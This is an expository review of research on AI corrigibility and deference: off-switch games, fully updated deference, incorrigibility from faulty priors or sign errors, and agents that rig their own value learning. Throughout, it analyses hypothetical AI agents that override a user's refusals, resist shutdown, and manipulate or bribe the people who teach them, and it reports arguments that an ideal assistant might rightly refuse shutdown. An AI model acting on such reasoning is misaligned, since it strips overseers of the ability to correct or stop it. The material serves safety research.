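*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this reply precise. In its model, a person gives the robot an order at each step. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them best. The robot can follow the order, or it can estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and act on that estimate. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra utility it can expect from using its own judgement.

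Suppose Alice orders the best hotel for her 80% of the time, and otherwise orders one worth 10 units less to her. If her assistant always obeys, she loses an average of 2 units per trip. An assistant that has learned her preferences perfectly avoids this loss, but it follows only 80% of her orders.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the person always orders the best action. If she never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far, so the robot follows it. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns enough to recognise some of them. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. A less rational person had more to gain from the robot's independence in the long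 run, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted.

These results assume that the robot's model of her preferences is accurate. If the model left out things she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. They propose that the robot obey every order during a trial period and check whether its model can explain them. With the estimation method they use, a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it. If it often disagrees, something is probably missing from its model, and it should go on obeying.

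Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to defer is rational in one sense. Given what Rob believes, a refusal from Alice is fairly likely to be an error, and the hotel is probably good for her. From the outside, this reasoning looks acceptable if Rob's prior (its starting probabilities) is reasonable, but it can look very bad if the prior is strange. The off-switch game appealed to researchers because it seemed to spare designers from writing down the correct utility function. If the machine always deferred, people could correct it whenever it was wrong. Neth argues that once people can make errors, the prior determines whether the machine defers, and that the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down as the correct utility function.

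The two hotels show how this can happen. Suppose Alice's error rate is 5% in both cases. If Rob starts with the range from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 16.7 and booking is worth 10, so Rob defers. If Rob starts with the range from −10 to 90, deferring is worth about 38.5 and booking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking. Alice may have the same preferences in both cases. If the hotel is really worth −8 to her, she can stop the booking in the first case but has no chance to in the second.

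A wasted hotel booking does little harm, but Neth also discusses Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident in the plan and doubts that it can read people's preferences correctly, it may go ahead without asking. Neth considers the objection that such cases might be very rare, and replies that a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. He adds that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time, so there is no good reason to think failures to defer would be extremely unlikely.

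Neth's argument shows that the first theorem doesn't guarantee that a machine will defer once it takes people's mistakes into account. It doesn't show how often a real machine would refuse, since that depends on the machine's confidence and the kinds of mistakes people make. With the second hotel and an error rate of 5%, Rob calculates that deferring would lose Alice only about 1.5 on average. A designer who suspected that Rob's prior was wrong might gladly accept that loss to keep control. Rob has no such reason, because it makes the calculation using that prior.

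## What happens when learning ends or the hypotheses are wrong

An agent that asks, waits or defers because it expects to learn something loses that reason once it has learned it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the problem of fully updated deference. He considered it an obstacle to any plan that uses an AI's uncertainty about its goal to make it accept correction.

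### When no question is worth asking

At the shelf, the robot began with a probability of 0.1 that the owner wanted to keep her things, so a truthful answer was worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. If the probability falls to 0.001 after some months of watching her, a truthful answer is worth only 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. That is less than the 1 the robot loses by asking, so it no longer asks. It stops once the probability drops below 0.02, well before it is certain. The probability can also fall that low without months of watching. If two people who are each right 90% of the time independently tell the robot that the things are clutter, it drops from 0.1 to about 0.0014.

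The owner's veto loses its value in the same way. If she decides wrongly just 1% of the time, her veto prevents an average loss of about 0.05 but causes one of about 0.1, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

This is fine if the things really are clutter, since the owner gets a clear shelf and fewer interruptions. But if the robot reached 0.001 by misreading her, it has stopped consulting the one person who could correct it.

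An agent can also stop deferring before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives an example. An AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush for the off switch. The AI then rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two hypotheses equally likely.

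Suppose that fully satisfying the true hypothesis is worth 100 and making the wrong product is worth nothing. Guessing is then worth 50, and so is making half of each. If the AI expects people to achieve 60 without it after they switch it off, shutdown is better than either. But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which hypothesis is true and act on it. That is worth 100 minus any value lost in finding out, so it is better than shutdown unless the loss is more than 40. The prospect of an answer, which made the robot in the garden wait, therefore makes this AI keep itself running.

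Yudkowsky considered two ways designers might limit what the AI expects to learn, and found that neither helped. If the AI believes that people's behaviour gives no evidence about the true goal, it can't learn from watching them, but it also has no reason to let them decide. If it believes that some of its uncertainty will remain whatever it observes, it will average over the remaining hypotheses and act like an agent with a fixed goal.

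*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on the website Arbital, describes an extreme case in which a very advanced agent knows that its goal depends on its programmers. It might take them apart, molecule by molecule, to learn everything about them, and then go ahead with its plans. A commenter asked whether such an agent would take only small steps if most of its hypotheses included enormous penalties for missing a small target. It probably would at first, but the same penalties would also make it more valuable to learn everything about the programmers.

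According to the entry, designers want an agent that allows for mistakes in its own formula for learning from people, in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". It is hard to see how an expected utility maximiser could do this. If it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it treats this as an observation, updates on it and trusts the result. Yudkowsky saw a possible lead in the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which an excellent predictor tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Like that man, a corrigible agent would have to believe that whatever it concludes will turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky did not claim to have such a design.

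### When the robot can learn from something else

A robot that still has a lot to learn may also have no reason to defer if it can learn from something other than the person's verdict, as *The Off-Switch Game* allows. For example, the first hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, and if she errs 5% of the time, deferring to her is worth 16.7 to Rob. Suppose Rob can instead consult a record of her past trips, which correctly indicates whether she would like a hotel 97% of the time. Following the record is worth 18 − 26 × 0.03 = 17.2, so if Rob has to choose between them, it uses the record.

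Alice doesn't regain her veto when Rob considers both the record and her answer. Suppose the record suggests she would like the hotel, but she refuses it. If the errors in the two sources are independent, there is still a 72% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is worth about 16 on average. Rob therefore books it against her wishes. This is good reasoning if the record is as reliable as Rob thinks. But if a software fault makes Rob misread the record, Rob overrides her refusal, which was the last chance to stop the booking.

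### When the prior leaves out the true goal

Suppose the owner wants to keep her things, but the robot gives this hypothesis a probability of zero. The value of information weights each hypothesis by its probability, so a truthful answer is worth 0 × 50 = 0 to the robot, and it won't ask if asking has any downside.

Telling the robot unprompted doesn't help, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero. Even if a thousand people told it that she wants her things, it would conclude that all of them were mistaken. If it also estimates how reliable people are, it will decide that they are very unreliable and may defer to them less about other things. If the robot started at 0.001 instead, and three people who are each right 90% of the time independently told it that she wants her things, the probability would rise to about 42% and the robot would leave the shelf alone.

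One commenter on the debate objected that a competent reasoner wouldn't behave like this. If people are right 90% of the time, nine independent mistakes would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence, and a reasoner whose hypotheses imply such a coincidence should look for new hypotheses. This is sensible, but updating over a fixed set of hypotheses never produces a new one. A designer would have to add a procedure for finding new hypotheses and decide what triggers it.

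Russell thought that an AI would become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. That seems easy to avoid by starting with a very wide range of hypotheses, but in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) doubts that designers can do this in practice. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for the assistance game.) Reasoning about every possible world and utility function is intractable, so a real system will rely on approximations, which may contain mistakes.

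### A sign error

Carey's examples are abstract games, but one of them can be applied to the shelf example with new numbers. Clearing the shelf is worth 2 if the things on it are clutter and −50 if the owner wants them, and the two cases are equally likely. Boxing the things is worth 1 in either case. The owner knows whether she wants them and gives the robot an order, but the robot decides whether to follow it. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot value clearing away things she wants at +54 instead of −50.

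A robot with this error treats clearing the shelf as best whatever the owner wants. It also assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time. If she tells it to box the things, it treats the order as one of her rare mistakes, learns nothing about what she wants and clears the shelf. In 5% of cases, the robot has this error and the owner wants the things. These cases reduce the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she can expect to be worse off with the robot than without it, whatever orders she gives.

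Now suppose she can also order the robot to shut down after it decides to clear the shelf but before it does any damage. Shutdown is worth 0. The faulty robot ignores this order too, because it thinks carrying on is worth at least 2.

The result changes if the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The owner can then tell the robot to box the things every time and shut it down if it starts to clear the shelf. She gains 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and loses nothing in the others, for an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about this code has a reason to avoid situations where she could give the order. If it can find another way to clear the shelf, she still loses 50.

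Carey chose these figures to make the point. If the possible loss were less than 29, the owner would still gain on average without a shutdown order. The example therefore doesn't show how often such errors would make a machine worse than useless. But it shows that uncertainty about the goal is not enough, because this robot was correctly uncertain whether the owner wanted her things. The mistake was in a part of its utility function that it treated as certain.

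The theorems about off switches and obedience don't apply here because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the person's goal from what it observes. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if the designers made critical errors elsewhere.

Tests for a faulty model, such as the trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues proposed, can fail for similar reasons. Carey imagines a robot whose software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. During the trial, the owner keeps ordering the good action. The robot thinks she is ordering the same action every time, as its model predicts, so it passes the test. After the trial, it always performs the bad action. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore all later shutdown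 orders.

### When the true goal is only unlikely

A person may be unable to correct a robot even if it gives her true goal a substantial probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. She wants one of two shapes. Her next block has to go at the side to build the shape she wants, but it could go at the side or on top to build the other.

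She puts the block at the side. The robot assumes that she chooses her moves as if she were working alone, and that she picks at random between equally good ones. On that assumption, someone who wanted the other shape would have made the same move half the time, so the move only doubles the odds of the shape she wants. If the robot gave that shape a probability of 30%, it now gives it 46%, which is still less than the other shape, so it completes the wrong structure. It also completes the wrong structure if she puts the block on top. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, even if she never makes a mistake.

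A better model of the person fixes this. If the robot expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal, it can reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. A block at the side then identifies the shape she wants, however unlikely the robot thought that shape was. The proof covers only games in which both players can match each goal to a distinct action and the robot gives the true goal some probability at the start. Within those limits, it shows that changing how a robot interprets evidence can make it correctable, without a rule that it must obey.

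### When the agent can influence the answers

In an assistance game, the robot can discover what the person wants but can't change it by asking. In other designs, the agent's goal is whatever its teachers tell it, which gives the agent a reason to influence what they say.

Suppose the robot's goal depends entirely on what the owner says about the shelf. It can score 10 by clearing the shelf if she says "clutter", but can only leave the shelf alone and score 0 if she says "keep". It therefore has an incentive to ask her just after she has tripped over something that fell off the shelf, when she is annoyed and more likely to say "clutter". A robot in an assistance game would gain nothing from this timing, because it would treat an answer given in annoyance as poor evidence of what she wants.

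*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses this problem with an example based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks there is an even chance that it should value cakes and an even chance that it should value deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which value is right, and it already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, make one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving both values equal weight, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask.

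If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask even if it had to give something up to hear the answer. An agent that understood people well could get the answer it preferred in many ways. Armstrong mentions asking when people are tired, using leading questions, and bribing or threatening them. The agent could also take over the communication channel and send itself that answer.

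To prevent this, he proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, its current probability for each set of values must equal the average probability it expects to give that set later. Bayesian beliefs about ordinary facts already work this way. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will make her expect rain should already expect it. Similarly, an agent that knows it will be told "cake" if it asks should already value only cakes, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

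The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which product is easy to make three of, but it will find out before it acts. It expects that, if it asks, the answer will be "the harder one is right". On average, this answer leaves each set of values at 50%, so the simple condition is satisfied. But an agent that asks will score 1, while one that doesn't will make three of the easier product and score 1.5. Armstrong's full condition rules this out. For every action a, fact h and utility function u,

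E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still allow manipulation.

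For example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse its goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

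Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world based on a child who asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 if the right career is banker, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is doctor. Each move loses the agent 0.1. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it first asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent recommends. The other agent's goal is fixed by what the mother would say. The table shows each agent's results, taking the mother's answer as correct.

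| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the agent knows this | Visits the mother to hear "banker", then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor, and the agent knows this | Asks neither and collects the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

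In the first case the standard agent asks a question even though it knows the answer, and in the second it avoids a question for the same reason. Someone who saw only the first case might think the agent was being careful and checking before it acted.

The other agent illustrates a general way to make learning uninfluenceable. If a person tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function she will write down in an hour, the agent can write one itself. If she tells it to maximise the function she would have written had she never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing one. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To rule out steering, designers would therefore have to get the learning process right in advance, and critics of the approach doubt they can. *Learning values versus indifference* describes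 a related dilemma. An agent that is unsure of its values has a reason to learn about them but also a reason to manipulate them, while an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values has neither reason.

### Whether full updating is a flaw

Russell defended his approach in replies that Astral Codex Ten published. He noted that in the off-switch game, the AI announces its plan and lets people stop it, whatever the plan is. He saw nothing wrong with a plan only to keep observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and he argued that if there is any chance of harm, the AI has a reason to ask first. Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring when more information is no longer worth gathering, that it can foresee this, and that it will protect itself in the meantime.

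Which of them is right depends on the AI's prior and on how it interprets what people do. If the AI gives the true goal some probability and interprets people's objections correctly, it learns from their attempt to stop it that observing does harm. If its prior leaves out the true goal, the attempt only makes it favour a different wrong hypothesis. The blog post likewise concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

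They also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Russell argued that if maximising a slightly wrong utility function still gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the AI. That is true because he defines a small error by its results. But a utility function can be almost right and still lead to terrible results. For example, a robot cook's utility function might correctly reflect its owner's preferences about 999 out of 1,000 ingredients but leave out her allergy to the last one.

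Russell compared designing a machine that learns preferences to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier than finding the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said a machine with a slightly wrong rule would still not let anyone correct it.

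Ivan Vendrov argued that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to Russell's approach. He set aside priors that exclude the true goal, since any supporter of the approach would regard them as a mistake. Without such a prior, he argued, an AI that resists shutdown does so because it believes shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, people would be making a mistake by their own standards if they shut it down. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, perhaps because of an error in its code, and such errors threaten almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov was more worried that developers would select AI systems for getting results and neglect the accuracy of their beliefs.

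Rohin Shah also thought it acceptable for an ideal assistant to refuse to be switched off. If a toddler wishes its parents dead during a tantrum, parents who care only about the toddler's interests will not grant the wish. By this reasoning, an AI can be aligned with what people want without being corrigible. Shah thought the real difficulties were choosing the prior and specifying how the AI should interpret evidence about what people want. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* explains why the second is hard. A robot that sees someone order Sichuan hot pot can't conclude that she likes it without assuming some link between what she orders and what she likes, because preferences are not simply facts about the world.

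Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that many people wanted corrigibility precisely because they expected designers to get these things wrong. It was meant as insurance, so that people could stop an AI that had learned the wrong goal. Vendrov's argument excludes the cases in which they would need it. In Carey's example, a working shutdown order prevents a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, so it is worth 2.5 to the owner on average, but the faulty robot calculates that obeying would only do harm. Christiano took the problem of fully updated deference to show that uncertainty about the goal can't provide this insurance once the AI has learned all it can.

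Vendrov mostly agreed, and suggested that the remaining difference was about how to explain the problem. He thought it was clearer to criticise the approach for relying on a correct prior and a correct reading of behaviour than to say that it violates corrigibility.

Christiano accepted that uncertainty about the goal could still be useful if AI systems are a long way from having learned all they can. He reported that Russell hoped cognitive science would improve quickly enough that designers would always have a good enough model of human preferences. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a way to get through a short period, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science themselves. But he doubted it would prevent the worst outcomes, because an AI doesn't need to learn much about people to know they don't want to be killed.

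## Rules added to make an agent cautious

An expected utility maximiser stops asking questions, waiting and deferring once it expects the losses from them to exceed the gains. A designer who wants the agent to stay cautious after that has to change how it chooses, for example by making it plan for bad cases instead of average ones.

### Inverse Reward Design

Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and drives straight through it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the function she wrote as evidence of what she wants.

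They call the written function a proxy. The robot assumes that Alice is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour she would value in the setting she designed it for:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here w is a goal hypothesis, and V is the reward, measured by w, that a robot can expect from following the proxy in the training setting. The number β reflects how good a designer the robot thinks Alice is. The robot then uses Bayesian updating to assign a probability to each goal hypothesis.

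The training setting contained no lava, so the hypotheses that lava is disastrous, harmless or excellent explain Alice's proxy equally well. The robot learns how she weighs grass against a longer route, but nothing about which of these hypotheses is true.

An expected utility maximiser can be unsure whether lava is harmful and still cross it. Suppose a robot thinks crossing a patch of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and that doing so also saves time worth 2. Crossing has an expected utility of 2, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average would waste the information about uncertainty that their method provides.

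Their robot instead draws a random sample of goal hypotheses and picks the route that does best under the worst hypothesis in the sample. If the sample includes all three hypotheses about lava, crossing scores −10 + 2 = −8 and the detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour. It would do this even if nobody could ever tell it what lava was worth.

The size of the sample affects how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the worst result in a sample tends to lie near a low percentile of all possible results. At the shelf, the robot assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the owner wants her things. A sample of five hypotheses has a 59% chance of missing this one, in which case the robot clears the shelf. A sample of fifty has a 0.5% chance of missing it.

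Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered about 5% of the test maps. They measured how often the robot's route entered lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot could recognise lava, but Alice had designed the proxy without considering it.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
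- The robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The proxy was a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and the target.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used those labels.

In the first three versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. The fourth version was much harder for both robots, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot evaluated it.

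The robot did better when it used the worst hypothesis for each square separately than when it used one worst hypothesis for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample often contains a hypothesis in which lava is bad, but seldom one in which every kind of terrain is bad.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the designer sets the zero of utility under each hypothesis, a choice that makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser. In the shelf example, leaving the things alone is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Suppose the designer sets clearing to 0 instead. Leaving is then worth −10 if the things are clutter and 50 if the owner wants them. The worst case is 0 for clearing and −10 for leaving, so the robot clears the shelf, although the owner's preferences under each hypothesis haven't changed.

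The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. One option is to give the robot's starting position the same value under every hypothesis, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In the lava task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. They think this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

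### Why a worst-case planner may not ask

A robot that avoids lava because it might be terrible will also avoid a pot of gold that was missing from its training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem. But a robot that plans for the worst case doesn't always have a reason to ask.

Suppose the robot at the shelf can ask the owner a question, which reduces utility by 1, and she always answers truthfully. An action's regret under a given hypothesis is how far its result falls short of the best one available. The table shows how three kinds of planner would score the robot's options. The expected utility maximiser uses a 90% probability of clutter.

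| | If clutter | If she wants them | Expected utility | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the shelf | 10 | −50 | 4 | −50 | 50 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 1 |

A worst-case planner leaves the shelf alone and doesn't ask, because asking could leave it with −1 and doing nothing guarantees 0. It would have no reason to ask even if asking were free, since asking would still guarantee only 0. A planner that minimises its greatest regret asks, because leaving clutter on the shelf would mean missing out on a gain of 10.

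A worst-case planner does ask if none of its other options is safe. Suppose clutter on the shelf is a fire hazard, so leaving it there is worth −20. The worst case for leaving the shelf alone is then −20, and the worst case for asking is still −1, so the robot asks. A designer who gives a worst-case planner a safe fallback may therefore remove its reason to ask questions.

The regret planner can be too cautious. It ignores probabilities, so it asks even when it is 99% sure that the things are clutter, whereas an expected utility maximiser would clear the shelf. It will also accept any loss below 10 to get an answer. For example, it still asks if the question reduces utility by 8, although asking then has an expected utility of 9 − 8 = 1, compared with 4 for clearing the shelf.

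The two rules differ only in their reference point. If the designer sets the best result under each hypothesis to 0, a worst-case planner will minimise its greatest regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried roughly a smoothed version of this reference point, but they used it to choose routes, and their robot could not ask questions.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use worst-case planning but add a separate rule for getting help. Their agent has a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any sequence of actions. At each step, it does the following:

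1. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share, β.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the plan for which this figure is highest.
3. It decides whether to follow that plan or let a mentor choose the next action. The mentor could be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

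In the third step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive amount, the agent hands over control to the mentor. It also hands over control whenever the worst-case value of its own plan is 0. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's plan has a worst-case value of 0.5 and the mentor would get 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent hands over control with a probability of 15%.

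The agent needs this rule because pessimism discourages it from trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the rule, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands over control approaches zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

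Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For a given event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The proof adds a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c is the second model's initial probability divided by the true model's.

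Until the event happens, no observation can favour the true model over the second one, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even know about it.

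If w is 0.1, c is 0.01 and β is 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With the same w and c, a guarantee of 90% requires a β of 0.9999, and 99% requires 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with better evidence about the world.

The result protects against unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. If nobody has ever cleared the shelf, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave it to the mentor, even if the owner would be delighted to see it clear. The result doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes about familiar actions. Suppose the robot has often cleared shelves and is unsure only whether the owner wants the things on this one. If it gives the hypothesis that she wants them a probability of 10%, it will consider that hypothesis when β is 0.95 but not when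 β is 0.85. If it misreads her behaviour and lowers the probability to 0.1%, it will ignore the hypothesis at either setting.

The guarantees also require that the true world-model be among those the agent considers. If it isn't, w is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The agent's models of the mentor must include the true one, and the rewards it actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. The mentor must be trustworthy, since the result doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation. Its calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the results about performance and handing over control hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long they take.

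### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A simpler rule is to ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops. If it later finds a vase in its way, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

An agent can't always learn safely by trial and error. In a problem that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell", an agent chooses once between two actions. One gives it a high reward for ever and the other a low reward for ever. Without other information, it can't learn which is which until after it has chosen.

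*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut and colleagues, adds a mentor who can show the agent what to do. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. This is demanding because a 99.9% chance of safety at each step gives only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

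*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* requires the gap between the mentor's and the agent's performance to approach zero as the number of steps grows. The number of questions must also grow sublinearly, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero. For example, an agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would have cut its rate from 1% to 0.1%.

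*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that collect ordinary rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm if its situation is close enough to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor. Plaut reports that both the number of questions and the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grow sublinearly with time, so the average loss per step approaches zero, though the total may keep growing.

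These results rely on what Plaut calls local generalisation, which means the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but less reliably as they become less similar. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which he considers unrealistic. He doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use, but he thinks it supports the general approach of asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

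The approach also needs a mentor, but Plaut describes a 2026 result with Liaw for an agent that has no one to ask and can always fall back on a safe policy worth 0. At first the agent acts only in situations close to those it knows from training, and then it gradually explores less familiar ones. Its total loss compared with the best possible policy is again sublinear. For this to work, rewards must change gradually as situations become less familiar, and each situation must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

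A familiarity rule can make a robot ask when an expected utility maximiser wouldn't. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that the things on a shelf are clutter, but the room looks unlike any it has seen. The rule makes it ask, although the answer is worth only 0.05. The rule can also stop the robot from asking a useful question. If the shelf looks just like one the owner told it to clear last year, the robot clears it without asking, even though she may have taken up collecting since then.

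Besides relying on familiarity, Plaut considers the objection that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. He replies that designers should make the agent uncertain about its true objective during training, so that it has an incentive to ask. His answer therefore combines an added rule with the argument from expected utility.

### Impact penalties

Designers can also make an agent cautious by penalising it for changing what it is able to do. Turner and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

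Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary reward i the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Scale(s) puts the penalty into standard units, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the robot is certain that the things on the shelf are clutter. Clearing the shelf is worth 10 and boxing the things is worth 6. One auxiliary function rewards the robot for holding an object from the shelf, and the other for staying charged. If it does nothing, it could collect 8 of the first reward and 12 of the second. Clearing the shelf reduces the 8 to 0, because the things are gone. Boxing them reduces it only to 7, because the robot can still get them out.

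The penalty is therefore 8 for clearing and 1 for boxing. One natural scale to divide these by is the total the robot could collect if it did nothing, which here is 20. Clearing is then worth 10 − 0.4λ and boxing is worth 6 − 0.05λ. The robot clears the shelf if λ is below about 11.4, boxes the things if λ is between that and 120, and does nothing if λ is higher. When it boxes the things, it chooses the more reversible action even though it is certain of its goal and expects to learn nothing.

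The formula also penalises gains in ability. If the robot picked up a master key that let it collect 8 more of an auxiliary reward, the penalty would be the same as for losing 8. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising changes in both directions helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

The choice of units matters less here than when an agent averages over goal hypotheses. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* proves that rescaling all the auxiliary rewards together or shifting their zero does not change the adjusted reward if the scale is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some reference action. It also proves that an agent learning by trial and error will eventually estimate the penalty correctly if the world has finitely many states and the agent keeps exploring all of them.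 In a world with irreversible mistakes, that exploration could cause the damage the penalty is meant to prevent.

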